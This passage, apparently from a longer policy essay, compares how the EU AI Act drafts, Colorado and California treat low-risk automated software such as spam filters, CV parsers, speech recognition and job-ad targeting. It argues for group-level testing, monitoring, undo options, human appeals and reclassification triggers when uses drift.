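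Colorado and California exclude some ordinary software by name. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes spam filtering and spell-checking outright, along with tools that people use solely to organise, route or summarise information for human review. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) have a similar list, but exclude the software only if it does not replace human decision-making.

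| | EU AI Act (with draft guidelines) | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Not listed as a use | Excluded by name | Excluded unless it replaces a human decision |
| Music recommendation | Not listed | Excluded as a product recommendation | Not a "significant decision" |
| Spam filter | Not listed as a use | Excluded by name | Excluded unless it replaces a human decision |
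| Sorting documents | Exempt if it doesn't evaluate them | Excluded if it only organises or routes | Covered only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Covered if it materially influences the decision | Covered if no qualified person is involved |
| Targeted job advertisements | High-risk | Excluded as advertising | Excluded as advertising |

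California's condition seems better, because the same program can do both trivial and serious work. An earlier CPPA draft gave the example of a spreadsheet whose formulas determine which employees to dismiss. The final definition omits the example but keeps the condition, so such a spreadsheet should still be covered if no person makes the decision.

Colorado once took the same approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), written for the law the state has now replaced, excluded spam filters and spell-checkers unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision. The new statute still limits the exclusion for spreadsheets, which must require human analysis and not use machine learning, but it doesn't limit the exclusion for spam filters.

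### A spam filter that closes accounts

The same spam score can lead to a hidden message or a closed account, but these are very different harms. Someone who loses an email account may also lose years of correspondence and the ability to reset her bank password. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), a notice about a newspaper article, reports that Green discusses Gmail account bans as an example of oversight that sometimes fails because reviewers have many cases and little time.

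Suppose a freelancing platform uses a spam model to filter messages, then lets it suspend anyone who sends 40 similar messages in an hour. A translator who applies for many jobs with the same covering letter is suspended and loses her income. Under the Commission's draft, permanently suspending a worker's platform account can amount to ending a work relationship, which is a high-risk use. California's exclusion wouldn't apply, because the software has replaced a human decision about contract work. But Colorado's law excludes spam filtering regardless of its consequences, and its employment provisions cover only relationships between employers and employees, so the translator would probably have no right to human review there.

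The platform can let the software hide messages without human review, but require a warning and a person's decision before a lasting suspension.

### A preparatory step that decides who is seen

The Commission's draft exempts software that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search, on the grounds that this has no material effect on who gets selected. That is true only if the software is about equally accurate for everyone's CV.

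Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 360 with degrees from the employer's country and 40 with foreign degrees. The software fails to record the degrees of 9 people in the first group and 12 in the second. A recruiter who searches the database for graduates sees none of these 21 people. Even if she judges everyone she sees fairly, the software has hidden 2.5% of the first group and 30% of the second from her, without scoring, ranking or profiling anybody.

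In its draft, the Commission addresses this by treating several components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, so the supplier would have to consider the extraction and the search together. But nobody is likely to raise the point unless somebody has compared the missing entries by group, because recruiters can't report people they never saw.

### Small errors that keep hitting the same people

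A wrong word in a dictated message is a minor nuisance, but speech recognition makes far more of these mistakes for some speakers than for others. The usual measure is the *word error rate*, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had roughly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for White speakers in the United States.

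Newer systems still have the problem. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary couldn't explain the results. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers, although for one model the gap between Black and White speakers was within the margin of error. The most accurate model overall got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers.

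If those rates held for everyday dictation, someone who dictates 500 words a day would have to correct about 42 of them in the first case and 14 in the second. At five seconds per correction, the difference comes to almost ten hours over 250 working days. Each mistake passes the test of small harm, but the total doesn't look small, and the same people bear it every day.

An organisation can't assume that the next version will solve this. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. With just 16 systems, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement in the other six. But they also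 found that a newer system could be much worse for a minority accent, by 65 points in the most extreme case.

Developers often don't look for this. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of 61 evaluations in developers' technical reports took some account of different accents. Even when the recordings are varied, a single average can hide the problem because speakers with minority accents contribute so little to it.

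Job advertisements can do similar harm without any apparent error. The Commission's draft classes software that targets these ads as high-risk because it affects who learns about a vacancy. It exempts ads placed by context, such as on a nursing website that anyone can visit, and targeting based on real requirements of the job. The draft offers a legal argument and doesn't measure how unevenly such ads reach people, but a calculation shows why the employer might not notice the unevenness.

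Suppose equal numbers of men and women are looking for work, and the software shows a vacancy to 60,000 of the men and 30,000 of the women. If 1% of those who see it apply, the employer gets 600 applications from men and 300 from women. It interviews a tenth of each group, so the selection-rate ratio among applicants is 1. But a woman looking for work was half as likely as a man to get an interview. An audit of the hiring software would find nothing wrong, and the women who never saw the ad can't appeal because they were never rejected.

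Colorado and California exclude all advertising. That makes sense for shoe ads, since missing one does almost no harm, but the exclusions also cover job ads.

### Uses that drift

Software can also be put to more serious uses without being changed. A call centre might buy speech recognition so that staff can search old calls. A year later, a manager uses the transcripts to count how often each employee follows the script, and the year after that, the lowest scores lead to dismissals. An employee whose accent the software handles badly now loses marks because it missed words she said. The original low-risk assessment may still be on file, and it was probably right when the software was only used to search calls.

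The European Commission explains that, under European law, an organisation can take on a supplier's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A supplier that advertises high-risk uses can't protect itself just by ruling them out in its terms of service. Under Colorado's law, a company can count as a tool's developer if it deliberately and substantially modifies the tool so that the law covers it.

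These rules help only if somebody notices the change. The manager who opened the transcripts may not know that anyone classified the software, and whoever classified it may not know how the manager uses the transcripts.

### Whether minor uses need a person at all

There is a good case for leaving human review out of minor automated decisions. Review can add mistakes, take time from more serious cases, and be more intrusive than the mistake it prevents. To check a spam filter's decisions properly, an employee would have to read strangers' private mail, and most people would rather look in the spam folder themselves.

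However, the organisation that decides a use is minor is usually the one that benefits from that decision. Mistakes can also harm people other than the users who can undo them, such as the musicians and the senders of hidden messages. And a user can't tell from her own corrections that the software fails people with her accent three times as often as others.

The second argument is convincing about the system as a whole but not about individual outputs. Having an employee approve each transcript or song would not reduce any of the problems in its examples. Solving them requires a person who is responsible for the software, knows what it is used for, and looks at its results by group.

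Not every organisation that uses the software needs to employ such a person. A bakery that uses a spell-checker on its menus can't sensibly test the program on a hundred kinds of surname, but the developer can do it once for all its customers. The bakery needs its own assessment only if it does something unusual with the output, such as rejecting job applicants whose letters contain too many errors.

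### What should replace case review

Testing by group before release catches errors that fall mostly on particular people, so those people don't have to discover them. The developer should report each group's error rate as well as the ratio between groups, as Ginjala and colleagues recommend. In their tests, the model with the smallest ratio between ethnic groups still got 41.6% of words wrong for Black speakers, and its ratio was small mainly because it performed badly for every group.

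The test also has to resemble actual use. On ordinary recordings, one model's error rate was 1.82 times as high for its worst-served accent as for its best-served accent. With added background noise, it was 2.96 times as high. A company that installs the model in a busy kitchen or a call centre needs the ratio measured with noise.

Each update needs a new test. On one large set of recordings, moving from the medium version of OpenAI's Whisper to the larger large-v3 reduced the overall error rate from 12.6% to 11.0%, but raised the rate for speakers with Indian accents from 13.2% to 19.0%. A company that looked only at the average would have installed the larger model. A rule blocking any update that makes a group's results substantially worse would have prevented this.

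*Monitoring* catches problems the tests didn't cover, such as new slang, a faulty microphone or a sudden change in who uses the service. Corrections and complaints are easy to collect, but they can be misleading. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people use dictation, and each person makes 14 corrections a day in the first group and 42 in the second. If 700 people in the second group stop using it, the remaining 300 make 12,600 corrections a day, fewer than the first group's 14,000. The company should therefore compare corrections per word dictated and find out who has stopped using the service. It should also check a sample of uncorrected outputs, since people report only the mistakes they notice.

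*Undo* lets users reverse mistakes that are obvious to them, if the original still exists. A spam filter should keep hidden messages for longer than people are usually away, and a transcription service should keep the recording for as long as anyone relies on the text. In one example from Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper changed a remark about growing "sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". The speaker would spot this at once, but someone reading the transcript a month later would see a normal sentence and need the recording to find the mistake.

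An *appeal to a person* catches serious individual mistakes that the user can't reverse, such as a wrongly closed account. It takes much less work than checking every decision. If a company closes 10,000 accounts a month, 5% of the owners appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the appeals takes about 167 hours, while reviewing every closure would take more than 3,300. The appeal form has to be available to people who can't log in, and the company should check a sample of the other 9,500 closures, because some people give up without appealing.

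Colorado's statute usefully defines who should hear an appeal. The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". The right to appeal applies only to decisions that the law covers, and only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Where the law excludes the software, people can appeal only if the organisation using it chooses to let them.

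The last replacement is a *trigger for reclassification*, a list of events after which the organisation must assess the software again. It catches drift, which the other four can miss because they may continue to work well for the original purpose. The call centre's list might include:

- another department or program starts to use the transcripts
- the transcripts begin to affect someone's pay, account or job
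- staff with new accents or languages join
- an update makes results worse for any group
- a mistake does more harm than the original assessment allowed for

Suppliers can help with the updates. Colorado requires developers of covered tools to tell their customers about changes likely to affect the output, but a customer with excluded software would have to require this notice in the contract. No supplier will report that a manager has started to score employees with the transcripts, so the call centre has to control access to them and ask each new user how they will use them. Somebody also needs the power to stop the new use until the assessment is finished. Otherwise the call centre could dismiss employees before anyone has tested the software on their accents.
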